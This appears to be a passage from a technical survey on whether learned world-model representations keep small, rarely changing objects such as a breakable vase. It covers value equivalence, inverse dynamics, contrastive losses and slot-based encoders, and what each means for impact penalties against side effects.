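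| The vase stays intact | 0.72 | 0.81 |

With only the task function in the set, both models are acceptable. Adding the vase function rules out the wrong one.

AUP depends on this kind of update. The quantity Qᵢ(s, a) in its penalty is the reward that auxiliary goal i gives for action a, plus γ times the best value attainable for that goal from the next state, which is one Bellman update of goal i's value function. So if a model is value equivalent for every action and for every auxiliary goal's reward and value function, it produces the same AUP penalty as the real environment, even if it is wrong about everything else. This follows from the definitions, but Grimm and colleagues did not test it. In practice, the designer would train the model to predict the auxiliary rewards and values along with those of the task. Grimm and colleagues mention an earlier model, the Predictron, that similarly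 learned from the values of invented rewards.

This is the most constructive result for impact penalties so far because it gives the designer a way, under several conditions, to put the vase back into the world model.

- **New rewards are needed.** Adding policies alone may achieve nothing. If the task reward ignores the vase and the vase affects nothing else, the value of every policy ignores it too, and proper value equivalence leaves it out even when the set contains all policies.
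- **The goals must differ.** A function that is a weighted sum of functions already in the set rules out no further models. In a world with 20 states and 3 actions, the transition probabilities have 1,140 free numbers. By Grimm and colleagues' formula, with one policy for each action, every independent function after the first lowers the upper limit on what remains free by 60, so it takes 20 functions to determine the model completely. A room seen through a camera has far more states than any designer could have auxiliary goals.
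- **The auxiliary rewards must come from somewhere else.** Training on rewards calculated from a latent that already omits the vase will not bring it back. Rewards calculated from the image can depend on the vase, but a random function of 4,096 pixels will usually depend on 9 of them only slightly.
- **Capacity is limited.** In Grimm and colleagues' experiments on small worlds, value-equivalent models did better than models trained to predict the next state, especially when the models were small. Their advantage came from ignoring things, and every auxiliary goal gives up some of it.

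The theorems also take the state as given. Grimm and colleagues leave open whether value equivalence could also train an encoder. If it did, an encoder that represented intact and broken vases identically could not give the right value for the vase goal in both cases, so the loss would at least favor distinguishing them.

### Keeping what actions change

Inverse dynamics is a training objective that uses no reward. A network learns to infer what the robot did between two moments from the latents at each. Information about clouds and television pictures does not help with this, so the objective does not train the encoder to keep it. Information about the vase might help, because the robot can break the vase. An objective that selects for control could therefore keep the whole top row of the table, where side effects occur.

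The simplest version infers one action from two consecutive latents, and it can merge states that are far apart. Suppose a robot in a corridor can step left, step right or stay. If the latent records only the remainder when the robot's position is divided by 3, the change in the remainder still reveals every action, but positions 0, 3 and 6 all have the same latent.

Lamb and colleagues (2022) avoid this with AC-State, a method that infers the first action from latents several steps apart. If the robot moves from position 0 to position 3 in three steps, its first step must have been to the right. The remainder is 0 at both positions, as it would be if the robot had stayed where it was, so the encoder has to record more than the remainder. AC-State also limits how much information the latent can hold, which removes everything that doesn't help to infer actions. They prove that, under certain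 assumptions, AC-State recovers the controllable part of the world and nothing else.

One of these assumptions is that the agent can get from any controllable state to any other in a limited number of steps. No sequence of actions mends a broken vase, so the proof does not cover this kind of damage. The number of steps is also hard to choose. *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (2024) points out that multi-step methods have to fix it in advance and may miss information that matters for control. It proposes a version of bisimulation that compares states by information about actions instead of by reward, and carries this information back through time.

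Even when the data include breakages, the state of the vase may add little information about the robot's action, because when the robot steps forward into the vase, its change of position already reveals the action. The vase helps only when the robot's position leaves the action uncertain. Suppose the robot stands in front of an intact vase and takes two random steps, each of them forward, back or no movement. In a third of cases it ends where it started, and its position then gives no clue to the first action. A broken vase would reveal that the robot went forward and came back. In those cases, knowing the state of the vase reduces uncertainty about the first action by 0.92 bits on average. But if the robot starts in front of an intact vase in only one recording in a thousand, the average reduction over all the data is about 0.0003 bits per example. A method that limits the information in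 the latent could easily leave out the state of the vase.

Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, found a different weakness. A latent that maximises forward information, which is what the current latent and action reveal about the next latent, is always good enough to learn the best policy. But a latent that maximises inverse information, which is what two latents reveal about the action between them, may not be. In a game where the agent has to catch falling fruit, for example, the agent's actions don't affect how the fruit falls, so an inverse model can ignore the fruit even though the agent needs to track it.

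An impact penalty mostly doesn't need to track things the robot can't affect, so this failure matters less for side effects than for the task. The forward measure's success offers limited reassurance, because the guarantee applies only to a latent that fully maximises the measure. LeWorldModel's loss has a similar aim, yet its latent still lost the red ball that the agent controlled.

### Unstable modes

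*Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest theory of what an inverse loss adds to latent prediction. A mode is a direction in which a system can drift from its resting point, and it is unstable if the drift grows by itself, like the tilt of a pole balanced on a cart. The paper proves that, for linear systems, a controller working from the latents can stabilise the system only if they reveal every mode that doesn't die away by itself.

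They then show that latent prediction with SIGReg can reach its lowest possible loss while dropping all the unstable modes. The reason is much the same as in Mootz and colleagues' example, where the encoder dropped a number that grew over time but never affected the one it kept. The model can predict the remaining number perfectly, and the encoder can rescale it to fit SIGReg's bell curve. Lutkus and colleagues prove that predicting further ahead does not remove this flaw.

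Toso and colleagues' remedy is a network that reconstructs the whole sequence of H actions from the first and last latents. If it does so without error on a linear system, and the recorded actions were varied enough, the encoder must keep every direction that the actions can reach within H steps. This guarantee doesn't depend on reward and is close to what an impact penalty needs, but its conditions are strict. The latent and the state must each have at least as many numbers as there are actions. A cart with a pole has four numbers in its state and one motor, so the guarantee covers at most four steps. In practice, Toso and colleagues do not require exact reconstruction.

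In their tests on a simulated cart and pole, the benefit of the inverse loss depended largely on the controller. They calculated one controller by treating the latent dynamics as linear near the balance point. It kept the pole up in none of ten trials when the model had learned with SIGReg, and in all ten with the inverse loss. Two other planners, which search through predicted futures, succeeded in at least nine trials out of ten with the SIGReg models, so the latent evidently still held the information needed for balance, in a form that the linear controller couldn't use. The inverse loss also helped a search-based planner on a two-legged walker, which covered 9.15 metres on average with the loss and less than a metre without it. Their encoder received readings from sensors on the robot's body as well as images, so these results may not carry over to a robot with only a camera.

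The theory also suggests that damage would get little weight. As action sequences get longer, the directions that actions move most come to match the unstable modes. Suppose a unit push changes the state equally along two directions, and the change then grows by 10 percent a step along one and stays constant along the other. The total squared responses are about 211 and 20 over 20 steps, and over 50 steps their ratio exceeds a thousand. A broken vase is like the second direction, because the damage lasts but doesn't grow. When the latent can't hold everything, an inverse loss should therefore favour the robot's balance, which is unstable, over the vase.

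Lutkus and colleagues solve the stability problem with a decoder that must reconstruct the full state from latents the model predicted many steps ahead. They tested it on a simulated flexible arm with 40 numbers in its state and one unstable mode. The resulting controller brought the arm back upright, but with the controller from a forward-prediction model, the arm hit the ground within 0.46 seconds. The method works because an unstable mode grows until it dominates the reconstruction error, so this method also favours things that grow.

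### A vase that the robot never touched

Selection by control is better than selection by reward for capturing side effects, because it is meant to keep whatever the agent can change, whether or not the reward includes it. In practice, it keeps only what the agent has changed in the training data. If no recording shows the robot touching the vase, the method treats the vase like the floor, as something the robot can't change, and leaves it out.

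Toso and colleagues' guarantee avoids this because it assumes a linear system, where a push has the same effect from any starting point. In such a system, recordings from one corner of the room could be enough to learn what the actions do. But a vase stays the same until the robot touches it and then changes completely, so recordings from elsewhere in the room don't show how it breaks. Reconstruction handles the vase better. In the earlier calculation, it kept a vase that was present in half of the frames even if nobody ever moved it, whereas an inverse loss doesn't reward keeping a vase that never responds to an action.

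If people guided the robot during the recordings, they would have steered around the vase. The vase's position would then help to infer which way the robot had turned, so an encoder trained on inverse dynamics might keep it. Lamb and colleagues' theory excludes this case by assuming that the recorded actions do not depend on anything outside the agent's control. Without that assumption, the latent could fill up with irrelevant things that people happened to react to, but it could also keep the things they steered around, which are useful for an impact penalty.

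Such recordings would train the encoder to represent where the vase stands, but they contain no broken vases, so the latent might not change when the robot breaks the vase.

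## Contrastive learning and small objects

Contrastive learning trains an encoder to match pairs, such as a video frame and the one that follows it, by picking out the true match from among frames from other moments. Like latent prediction, this method never rebuilds an image, so the number of pixels an object covers does not enter the loss. It has given some of the best measured results on small objects. But the encoder only has to learn enough to tell the frames apart, and in a room with a clock on the wall, it could do that using the clock alone, without representing the vase.

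### A batch of four frames

The usual contrastive loss is called InfoNCE. For a batch of N frames x₁ to x_N, each with its true next frame y₁ to y_N, the loss is

L = −(1/N) · Σᵢ log [ exp f(xᵢ, yᵢ) / Σⱼ exp f(xᵢ, yⱼ) ]

The function f scores how well two frames fit together, using only the encoder's representations of them. The fraction is the probability that these scores assign to the true partner among the N candidates. The loss is close to zero when every true pair scores far above the mismatched ones.

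Suppose a batch has four frames from the robot's room, taken at different times of day, and the vase is broken in two of them. A pair of frames scores 5 points for each feature that the encoder records and that is the same in both frames.

| What the encoder records | Loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.39 |
| Whether the vase is broken | 0.70 |
| The time on the wall clock | 0.020 |
| Both | 0.007 |

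The table would be the same whether the vase covered 900 pixels or 9. This formula has no equivalent of reconstruction's variance threshold, which a small object may not reach.

Recording the vase's condition lowers the loss by 0.69 on its own, but by only 0.013 once the encoder has recorded the clock. Any other feature that differs between all four frames, such as the angle of the sunlight, would have the same effect as the clock. If the vase is intact in all four frames, recording it adds 5 points to every score. These points cancel out in the fraction, so recording the vase doesn't lower the loss.

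### Twenty-two Atari games

The main controlled comparison of contrastive and reconstruction methods on small objects is *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (Anand, Racah et al., 2019). It used 22 games for an old console that kept the whole state of a game in 128 bytes of memory. Anand, Racah and colleagues used annotated copies of the games' code to work out which bytes stored the position of the player, the ball, the enemies and so on. They labelled about 300 variables, 27 of which were coordinates of small objects, such as balls and missiles, in 12 of the games.

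They trained several encoders with the same architecture, each turning a frame into 256 numbers. They then froze the encoders and trained linear probes to read each variable, using 35,000 frames for training and another 10,000 for testing. They scored the probes by F1, which is 1 for a perfect probe and falls when the probe reports a position wrongly or misses one.

The comparison included a variational autoencoder, a model that predicts the pixels of the next frame, and two contrastive methods. The contrastive methods were Contrastive Predictive Coding (CPC), which matches the present latent with later ones, and the team's own Spatiotemporal DeepInfomax (ST-DIM). The supervised encoder learned from the labels, so its score is a rough ceiling. The table gives the scores for small objects, first on frames from random play and then on frames from an agent trained on each game for 50 million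 steps.

| Method | Random play | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the commonest value | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Untrained network | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Pixel prediction | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| CPC | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| ST-DIM | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Supervised | 0.66 | 0.65 |

On small objects, the autoencoder did no better than a network with random weights. Anand and colleagues think the pixel loss is the likely cause. The trained methods rank in the same order on frames from random play and frames from a trained agent, so the ranking is less likely to depend on how the frames were collected. But CPC's lead over pixel prediction is 0.11 on random play and only 0.04 on the trained agent's frames. CPC was also slightly worse than pixel prediction at locating the player's own character (0.43 against 0.48 on random play).

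None of these self-supervised encoders received any reward, so their training did not favor keeping a ball because it mattered for the score. In a preliminary test, the team also probed the network inside the reward-trained agents. Its features averaged 0.27 over all variables, against 0.38 for an untrained network. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent never scored a point, the figures were 0.07 and 0.68. This fits the concern that an encoder trained on reward discards whatever the reward doesn't depend on.

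The benchmark doesn't test whether a model represents objects that rarely change, which is a serious gap for studying side effects. Anand and colleagues removed every variable with entropy below 0.6 so that the probes had something to predict. They don't give the unit, but even if it is bits, a yes-or-no variable would have to take its rarer value in at least about 15 percent of frames to stay in. A variable for whether a vase is broken would be removed if the vase were broken in only one frame in a thousand. The scores are still good evidence about small objects that move often.

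### A separate loss for each patch

ST-DIM differs from ordinary contrastive learning in applying InfoNCE to parts of the image. A layer in the middle of the encoder produces a grid of feature vectors, each of which covers about a sixteenth of the frame. ST-DIM computes one loss by matching each patch with the same patch in the next frame, and another by matching the latent of the whole frame with every patch of the next frame. Written for the patch in row m and column n, the score in the first loss is

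f(xₜ, xₜ₊₁) = φₘₙ(xₜ)ᵀ W φₘₙ(xₜ₊₁)

where φₘₙ is the patch's feature vector and W is a learned matrix. The total loss adds up the results over all patches.

This makes it harder for one feature to satisfy the whole loss. In the robot's room, the wall clock identifies the frame, but a patch of floor on the other side of the room doesn't contain the clock. To match that patch with its partner, the encoder has to find something on the floor that differs between frames. The vase is an obvious candidate if it is there in some frames and absent in others. The second loss then pushes the same information into the latent of the whole frame, which a planner or a penalty would use. The encoder could still use a moving shadow on the same patch instead of the vase.

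Anand and colleagues tested variants of ST-DIM on frames from random play. On small objects, the full method, which also matches patches within frames, scored 0.51, a variant that matched only whole frames scored 0.37, and pixel prediction scored 0.31. Removing the patches therefore eliminated about 0.14 of ST-DIM's 0.20 lead over pixel prediction. The models differ in other ways too, but this suggests that the patches account for more of the result than the contrastive loss does.

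Another variant used frames from a different game as the mismatched candidates. It scored 0.18, about the same as an untrained network. The encoder could solve that task by recognising the game, without locating the ball.

*Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Partially Observable Atari Games* (Meng, Goodwin and colleagues, 2023) reports a rerun of ST-DIM on 20 games, 19 of them from the original set, with a score of 0.53 for small objects. When Meng and colleagues covered 40 percent of each frame with random noise before probing, the score fell to 0.21. Even an encoder trained with labels on the noisy frames scored 0.21. When they also added noise during ST-DIM's training, its score rose to 0.47. A robot whose camera gets dirty might therefore lose track of small objects that its encoder used to represent, unless its training included dirty images.

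### The clock in Boxing

One of the 22 games, Boxing, has a clock on the screen showing the time left in the round. It also shows the scores and two boxers seen from above, both much larger than a ball or a missile. The table gives F1 scores for four methods.

| Variable | Pixel prediction | CPC | ST-DIM, whole frames only | ST-DIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 0.27 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Enemy, horizontal position | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.51 |
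| Enemy, vertical position | 0.42 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Player, horizontal position | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Player, vertical position | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.37 |

CPC read the clock well but could hardly locate the boxers. Neighbouring frames show nearly the same time and frames from other moments show different times, so an encoder can match almost every pair by reading the clock. Pixel prediction did poorly on the clock because the clock covers few pixels, but it did far better on the boxers. ST-DIM's use of patches largely solved CPC's problem with the boxers, though pixel prediction still located both boxers slightly better vertically.

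Anand and colleagues conclude that contrastive methods favour features that take many different values, whatever their size, while pixel-based methods favour large objects. They suggest combining the two. Neither method favours a vase that is either intact or broken, because the vase is small and its state has only two values.

The effect on an impact penalty would depend on the baseline. If the penalty measures distance from the starting state, it rises as the clock runs, whatever the agent does. If it compares each action with doing nothing for the same length of time, the clock shows the same time in both cases and cancels out, but the rest of the latent barely records where anyone is standing.

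### One feature can crowd out another

Researchers call the clock's effect feature suppression. Chen, Luo and Li (2020) studied it in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, using images in which they controlled the competing features. They used SimCLR, a contrastive method for still images that makes each pair by altering one image in two ways, for example by cropping it at random.

In one experiment, each image contained two handwritten digits on a 112-by-112-pixel canvas. One digit always measured 20 by 20 pixels, and the other was enlarged. The table shows how often a linear classifier could identify the small digit from the trained encoder's output.

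| Size of the other digit | SimCLR | Supervised |
|---|---|---|
| 20 × 20 | 98.7% | 99.1% |
| 50 × 50 | 87.5% | 99.2% |
| 60 × 60 | 24.9% | 99.1% |
| 80 × 80 | 20.3% | 99.0% |

An untrained network scored 16.5 percent, so SimCLR learned almost nothing about the small digit. Pixel count no longer appears in the loss formula, but an object's size still affects what a network learns first. Once the large digit is enough to match the pairs, little loss remains to train the network on the small one. SimCLR learned both digits when both were small, even though random crops may have cut them out of some views, so cropping alone doesn't seem to explain the failure.

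The number of objects affected accuracy much less than their relative size did. Accuracy stayed at about 99 percent with up to eight digits of equal size on the canvas. A room full of small objects may therefore be easier for this kind of encoder than a room with one vase and one large sofa. The small digit covered 3 percent of its canvas, about fifteen times the vase's share of the camera image.

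In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues gave each image a random number, stored in extra channels that were identical in both views. A few bits of this number were enough to stop SimCLR from learning the digits in the image, but they hardly affected a variational autoencoder. The batch size helps explain this. Picking one image out of 64 takes 6 bits, so an encoder that has extracted 6 suitable bits has little left to gain. Each further bit requires a batch twice as large, so 30 bits would need more than a billion images.

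Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) prove in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* that an encoder can discard any given feature and still reach the lowest possible contrastive loss. Another encoder that distinguishes the feature's values reaches the same loss, so more training or a better optimiser would not rule out the first. The proof assumes that the number of mismatched candidates is unlimited and that each feature varies enough to fill the whole latent space by itself.

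They also trained 33 encoders on images that varied in colour, shape and texture. Encoders with a lower loss tended to learn colour better but shape and texture worse. When they made the matching harder by giving more weight to candidates that looked similar, the encoders learned shape and texture better and colour worse. Their second proposition explains this trade-off. If all the frames in a comparison share some feature, as in the batch where every vase was intact, any encoder that minimises the loss suppresses that feature.

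An engineer can use this to keep the encoder from relying on the clock. If all the candidates for a match come from different recordings but show the same time, the encoder has to use something else to tell them apart. The engineer only has to identify the distraction and doesn't need to know that the vase matters. But a room has many distractions, and after one is removed, the encoder may just rely on another.

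Robinson and colleagues propose a method that doesn't require naming what the encoder should record. During training, it shifts the latents so that true pairs score lower and mismatched pairs score higher, then averages the resulting loss with the ordinary one. If the shift is 2 points each way in the four-frame example, an encoder that records only the clock has a shifted loss of 0.74 instead of 0.020. Recording the vase as well lowers the shifted loss to 0.32, so training again favors recording it. Robinson and colleagues report less suppression and better results on ordinary and medical images. The method can't help if the vase never breaks in the data, because its condition still cancels out.

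Feature suppression remains a fairly open problem. *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) notes that few methods address it directly. One adds a reconstruction loss, much as Anand and colleagues suggested, but the paper describes this as too computationally demanding for very large models. Robinson and colleagues also cite earlier work in which adding an autoencoder preserved some features but lost others.

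### What the altered views erase

SimCLR and similar methods rely on image alterations called augmentations, such as random crops, flips, blurring and colour changes. Engineers choose them to remove details that shouldn't matter. Without colour changes, for instance, SimCLR tends to match two crops of a photograph by their overall colours and learns less about the objects in it.

von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, describe the result mathematically. They call whatever the augmentations leave unchanged the content of an image, and whatever they may change its style. Under certain assumptions, they prove that contrastive training recovers all of the content and separates it from the style. This doesn't contradict Robinson and colleagues, because the proof uses a latent with just enough numbers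 for the whole content, while in the other setting a single feature can fill the latent.

The choice of augmentations affects which damage counts as style, and so which side effects the encoder ignores. Random changes of colour train it to ignore a wine stain on the rug or a scorch mark on the table, and blurring trains it to ignore a hairline crack. Random crops train it to ignore where the vase stands and, if they often cut the vase out, whether there is a vase at all. The random image shifts that Morihira and colleagues blamed for lost small objects may be a mild case of the same problem.

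CPC and ST-DIM get their pairs from time instead. Whatever stays the same from one frame to the next counts as content, which works well for a lasting condition such as the vase's. A flying ball changes position between frames, so its position would count as style, yet ST-DIM captured small moving objects better than any other self-supervised method in the comparison. The theorem only shows what an encoder can safely discard, and a latent of 256 numbers may have room for more than the content. An engineer who trains on pairs of frames should still check whether the software also applies crops or colour changes by default.

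### Rare changes and uneven groups

InfoNCE favours features that divide the frames evenly. Recording whether a vase is broken can lower the loss by at most 0.69 if half of the vases are broken, and by at most about 0.008 if one in a thousand is. At the lower rate, 94 percent of random batches of 64 frames, the size that Anand and colleagues used, would contain no broken vase.

In *The Hidden Uniform Cluster Prior in Self-Supervised Learning* (2022), Assran, Balestriero and colleagues show that the preference extends well beyond InfoNCE. They prove that several popular losses behave like a clustering method that works best with groups of about equal size, though the proof for SimCLR needs some extra assumptions. These losses all include a term that spreads the latents out to prevent collapse.

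To test this, they trained encoders on the same photographs but changed which ones appeared together. Normal batches drew on 960 object classes, while uneven ones drew on 8 for SimCLR and 2 for two related methods. Uneven batches lowered SimCLR's classification accuracy by 11.2 percentage points and the other two methods' by 17.7. A model trained by reconstructing hidden parts of the image lost 0.1 points. Each photograph appeared equally often overall, so the drops in accuracy came from the make-up of the batches. A robot's training might well have the same problem if each batch draws on a few recordings from a few rooms.

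Their second test is closer to the vase example. They put a small handwritten digit in the corner of each photograph and made some digits more common than others. When the loss favoured groups of equal size, the encoder discarded the digit, and the images it placed close together showed different digits. Images with the same digit ended up together when the loss instead favoured groups that matched the digits' real frequencies. The imbalance was mild. By their formula, the most common digit appeared in about 20 percent of images and the rarest in about 6 percent, whereas a break that appears in one frame in a thousand is far rarer. The test also used a clustering method rather than InfoNCE, and its results are example images, with no probe score.

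The remedy is also hard to apply, because an engineer would need to know roughly how often each kind of thing occurs, and nobody has that information for side effects. On photographs of plants and animals, where some species are much more common than others, a loss matched to the true frequencies raised accuracy on species from 29.1 to 32.1 percent. On an evenly balanced collection, a loss designed for uneven groups lowered accuracy from 41.9 to 22.0 percent.

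*Self-supervised Learning is More Robust to Dataset Imbalance* (Liu, HaoChen and colleagues, 2021) seems at first to report the opposite. Across many image datasets, class imbalance harmed self-supervised encoders less than supervised ones. In the clearest experiment, five common classes had 5,000 images each and five rare classes had 10 each. The right half of each common image contained random fragments that resembled the rare classes but were unrelated to the image's label. SimCLR learned from these fragments, and a classifier using its features later identified the rare classes 70.1 percent of the time. The figure was 44.3 percent with a supervised encoder, which had not learned from the fragments.

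The two results are compatible. Liu and colleagues compare self-supervised learning with supervised learning, and their explanation is that features useful for recognizing rare things often occur in common images too. If the robot's ordinary recordings contain gravel, torn paper or scattered toys, an encoder may learn features that also respond to shards. If nothing in the recordings looks like a broken vase, this advantage disappears. The rare classes in Liu and colleagues' study also differed from the common ones across half of the image, while a broken vase changes only a few pixels in a familiar room.

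They propose a training method that finds rare images without labels, by looking for latents with few others nearby, and regularises the encoder more strongly on those images. This raised accuracy on one uneven dataset from 84.3 to 85.6 percent, close to the 85.8 percent for a balanced one. But the method would probably miss the broken vase. If the encoder gives a broken vase nearly the same latent as an intact one, that latent has many neighbours, so the method treats the image as common.

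### The 2019 ranking and newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the Atari comparison with contrastive world models from 2025 or 2026, so it is uncertain whether the ranking still holds. The closest recent work, *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026), suggests that the low scores for pixel-based methods are out of date. Zhang probed two image-generating models, DIAMOND and IRIS, using the same memory labels for two of the games. IRIS compresses a frame into 16 codes and predicts the codes that follow.

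In Pong, linear probes explained at least 95 percent of the variance in the ball's position for both models. In Breakout, where a wall of bricks fills part of the screen, the probes explained 81 to 85 percent of the variance in the ball's horizontal position and 57 to 58 percent in its vertical position. They explained over 99 percent for the much larger paddle. Small objects are still harder to capture, especially in a busier scene, but a modern generative model can keep a good deal of information about them.

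These figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2019, because Zhang measured explained variance instead of F1 and used larger models on only two games. The results also depend on which layer is probed. In DIAMOND, a linear probe could locate the Breakout ball from the most compressed layer, but in several other layers it did worse than guessing the average position.

Newer models that predict latents have also scored highly, but on easier tests. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), an independent reproduction of LeWorldModel, reports a correlation of 0.997 between the agent's true position and a linear probe's estimate of it in a two-room world. LeWorldModel isn't contrastive, and the agent is the main thing that moves in that world, so the result provides little evidence about competition from other objects.

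The effect of the patches seems the most likely of the 2019 study's findings to last, because Anand and colleagues measured it by changing one method and keeping the rest the same. The ranking of contrastive and pixel-based methods is less secure, because it rested on an autoencoder and a pixel predictor that are now old, and even then it reversed in Boxing.

Zhang also tested whether the models use the information that the probes can decode. In Breakout, he shifted IRIS's internal state along the directions the probes had found for the paddle and the ball. Both shifts changed the model's predictions, but the paddle shift changed them about 16 times as much as an equal shift for the ball. An impact penalty calculated from such predictions could respond weakly to a small object even when a probe can find it.

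## Object-centric representations

The encoders described so far mix everything in the room into one list of numbers, so representing the clock, the sofa and the wallpaper leaves less capacity for the vase. Object-centric methods divide the latent into parts, which researchers often call slots, and try to give each object its own, so that the vase gets as many numbers as the sofa.

Papers on these methods tend to merge three questions: whether the latent represents the object, whether it also records the object's state, such as intact or broken, and whether the agent gets better at its task. An impact penalty for breaking a vase needs both the vase and its condition in the latent, and a better task score doesn't show that either is there. *Event-Conditioned Diagnostics of Kinematic, Contact, and Object-Permanence Structure* (2026) notes that work on object-centric dynamics usually aims at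 better prediction, planning or generalisation, and less often examines how the latent changes when something physically different happens, such as a vase breaking.

### How slots compete for an image

Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, introduced the method that many later models build on. It works as follows:

1. A convolutional network turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, each describing a small area and its position.
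2. The program draws K starting slots at random from a bell curve with a learned mean and spread. The designer chooses K.
3. The program scores every feature against every slot. It then turns each feature's scores into shares that add up to 1 across the slots.
4. Each slot takes an average of the features, weighted by its shares, and a small recurrent network uses this average to update the slot.
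5. The program repeats steps 3 and 4, three times in the original experiments.

If Mᵢⱼ is the score of feature i against slot j, the slot's share of that feature is

shareᵢⱼ = exp(Mᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(Mᵢₗ)

The sum runs over the slots, so a slot that takes more of a feature leaves less for the others. The slots compete in this way, and over the repetitions each tends to settle on one object.

A decoder then turns each slot into an image and a mask. The program scales the masks to add up to 1 at every pixel and uses them as weights to combine the images into one. Training without labels reduces the squared error between this combined image and the original.

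The averaging in step 4 could give a small object more weight if the object has its own slot. Suppose there are 1,024 features, of which the vase occupies one and the floor 300. The vase makes up the whole average in a slot of its own, but only about 0.3 percent in a slot it shares with the floor. Breaking the vase would therefore change the input of its own slot about 300 times as much as it would change the input of the shared slot.

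Slot attention worked well on simple scenes. Locatello and colleagues compared its masks with the true outlines using the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which is 0 for a random grouping of pixels and 100 percent for a perfect one. On rendered images of up to six plain solids, slot attention scored 98.8 percent, while an ordinary network in its place scored 60.4 percent. On flat shapes that could overlap, slot attention scored 91.3 percent and the ordinary network 60.3 percent.

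### Why the vase may not get a slot

The training loss is still squared pixel error. In the earlier calculation, the vase covered 9 pixels and differed from the floor by 0.5, so drawing it correctly reduces the loss by 9 × 0.25, or 2.25. Correcting an error of 0.05 on each of 900 sofa pixels also reduces the loss by 2.25. A spare slot therefore reduces the loss equally whether it is used to draw the vase or to shade the sofa better. If the vase is in only 1 percent of the images, drawing it reduces the average loss per image by only 0.0225.

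Later slot models mostly keep some form of this loss. SOLD (2024), a world model for robot manipulation, adds a pixel error to the error in predicting the next slots. Dyn-O, a world model for video games, reconstructs the features of a pretrained encoder as well as the pixels.

The number of slots matters too. Locatello and colleagues used seven slots for scenes of up to six objects, and four for scenes of three. A living room can easily contain more objects, but an engineer can add slots after training. One of their models, trained with seven slots, still separated objects well when given eleven slots and scenes of up to ten objects.

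Step 3 makes the slots account for every feature, but this does not guarantee that they represent every object. The floor's slot can take the vase's feature, and the decoder can then reconstruct plain floor where the vase stood, with a loss of 2.25. Locatello and colleagues expected their model to struggle with complicated backgrounds and textures, which most rooms have.

Slot encoders can fail to separate objects even in a simple scene. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (Nazirjonov, Prasanna et al., 2026) examined VideoSAUR, a slot encoder for video, on the block-pushing task Push-T. The scene contains little besides the agent, the block and the goal, yet VideoSAUR split objects between slots and mixed them with the background. SlotContrast, a newer encoder that keeps slots more consistent over time, gave each of the three its own slot.

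### Scores that can hide a missing vase

The usual measure of slot quality is foreground ARI (FG-ARI), which leaves out all true background pixels. Nazirjonov and colleagues also report mean best overlap (mBO). mBO matches each true object with the slot mask that fits it best, divides the area they share by the total area they cover, and averages the results over all objects.

The two measures treat small objects very differently. Suppose that in a 64-by-64-pixel image of a room, a sofa covers 900 pixels, a chair 300 and a vase 9, and the slots perfectly separate everything except the vase. The table gives the scores calculated from the definitions.

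| Where the vase's pixels go | FG-ARI | mBO |
|---|---|---|
| A slot of their own | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The chair's slot | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| The background's slot | 1.00 | 0.67 |

When the background's slot absorbs the vase, FG-ARI still gives a perfect score, because it excludes the true background pixels and the vase's 9 pixels then look like a separate group. mBO counts the vase as one of three objects, so it falls by a third, but in a room with 20 objects it would fall by only 0.05.

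A better measure for side effects would be small-object recall, the share of small objects that some slot covers reasonably well. The headline scores for these systems average over objects of all sizes, so they don't measure this. Nazirjonov and colleagues caution that slot metrics are less informative when the relevant objects are small, as in Cube, a simulated robot-arm task.

*Dyn-O* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures how much the slots improve when the encoder is trained with masks from SAM2, a pretrained segmentation model. The masks limit each slot to one segment of the image. They are gradually removed during training, so the finished encoder works without them. In a game about fish, FG-ARI was 0.54 for a similar encoder that never used masks, 0.80 for Dyn-O, and 0.96 for a version that always used them.

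Without SAM2's masks, the encoder often split one fish between several slots. Dyn-O doesn't need a list of objects, which makes it more promising for a vase that the designer has not thought of. But SAM2 has to segment the vase first, and the encoder has to keep representing it after the masks are removed. If the encoder put the vase in the background's slot, FG-ARI would not detect the error.

### A particle for every patch

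*Latent Particle World Models* (Daniel, Qi and colleagues, 2026) replaces slots with particles. Each particle starts from one patch of the image and can move only within a region around that patch. It has six numbers for position, size, depth and transparency, and several more for appearance. One more particle describes the background. The decoder draws each visible particle as a small picture and pastes it onto the background.

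A particle near the vase cannot move across the room to describe the sofa, which gives the vase some protection. An impact penalty could also easily use the particle's explicit position and size. But the model is a variational autoencoder, so it is trained to minimize pixel error plus a KL term that grows with the amount of information it encodes. Only visible particles add to the KL term, so the model can reduce it by making the vase's particle transparent. The vase's pixels then become part of the background image, which the model compresses into a single vector, and a small vase may be lost there.

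Daniel and colleagues tested the model, LPWM, mainly on video prediction. They compared it with a model of the same size that uses fixed patches. Their metric was Fréchet Video Distance, which is lower when generated videos are more like real ones. On a set of real robot videos with language instructions, LPWM scored 47.8 and the patch model 146.9. On another robot dataset the two were almost equal, at 163.9 and 164.4.

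Daniel and colleagues also report that objects persist through LPWM's predicted videos, while competing models blur or deform them. This suggests that the particles represent the objects, but a video score averages over the whole frame, so one missing vase would barely change it. LPWM depends on recordings with little camera movement, so it suits the fixed camera above the robot's room better than a camera on the robot.

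### When people choose the objects

In *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Jelley and colleagues (2025) have a person point out the objects. Their method builds on STORM, an agent that, like Dreamer, learns inside a world model trained by reconstruction. In Hollow Knight, a video game with detailed scenery and difficult boss fights, STORM reproduced the background well but missed the player's character and the boss.

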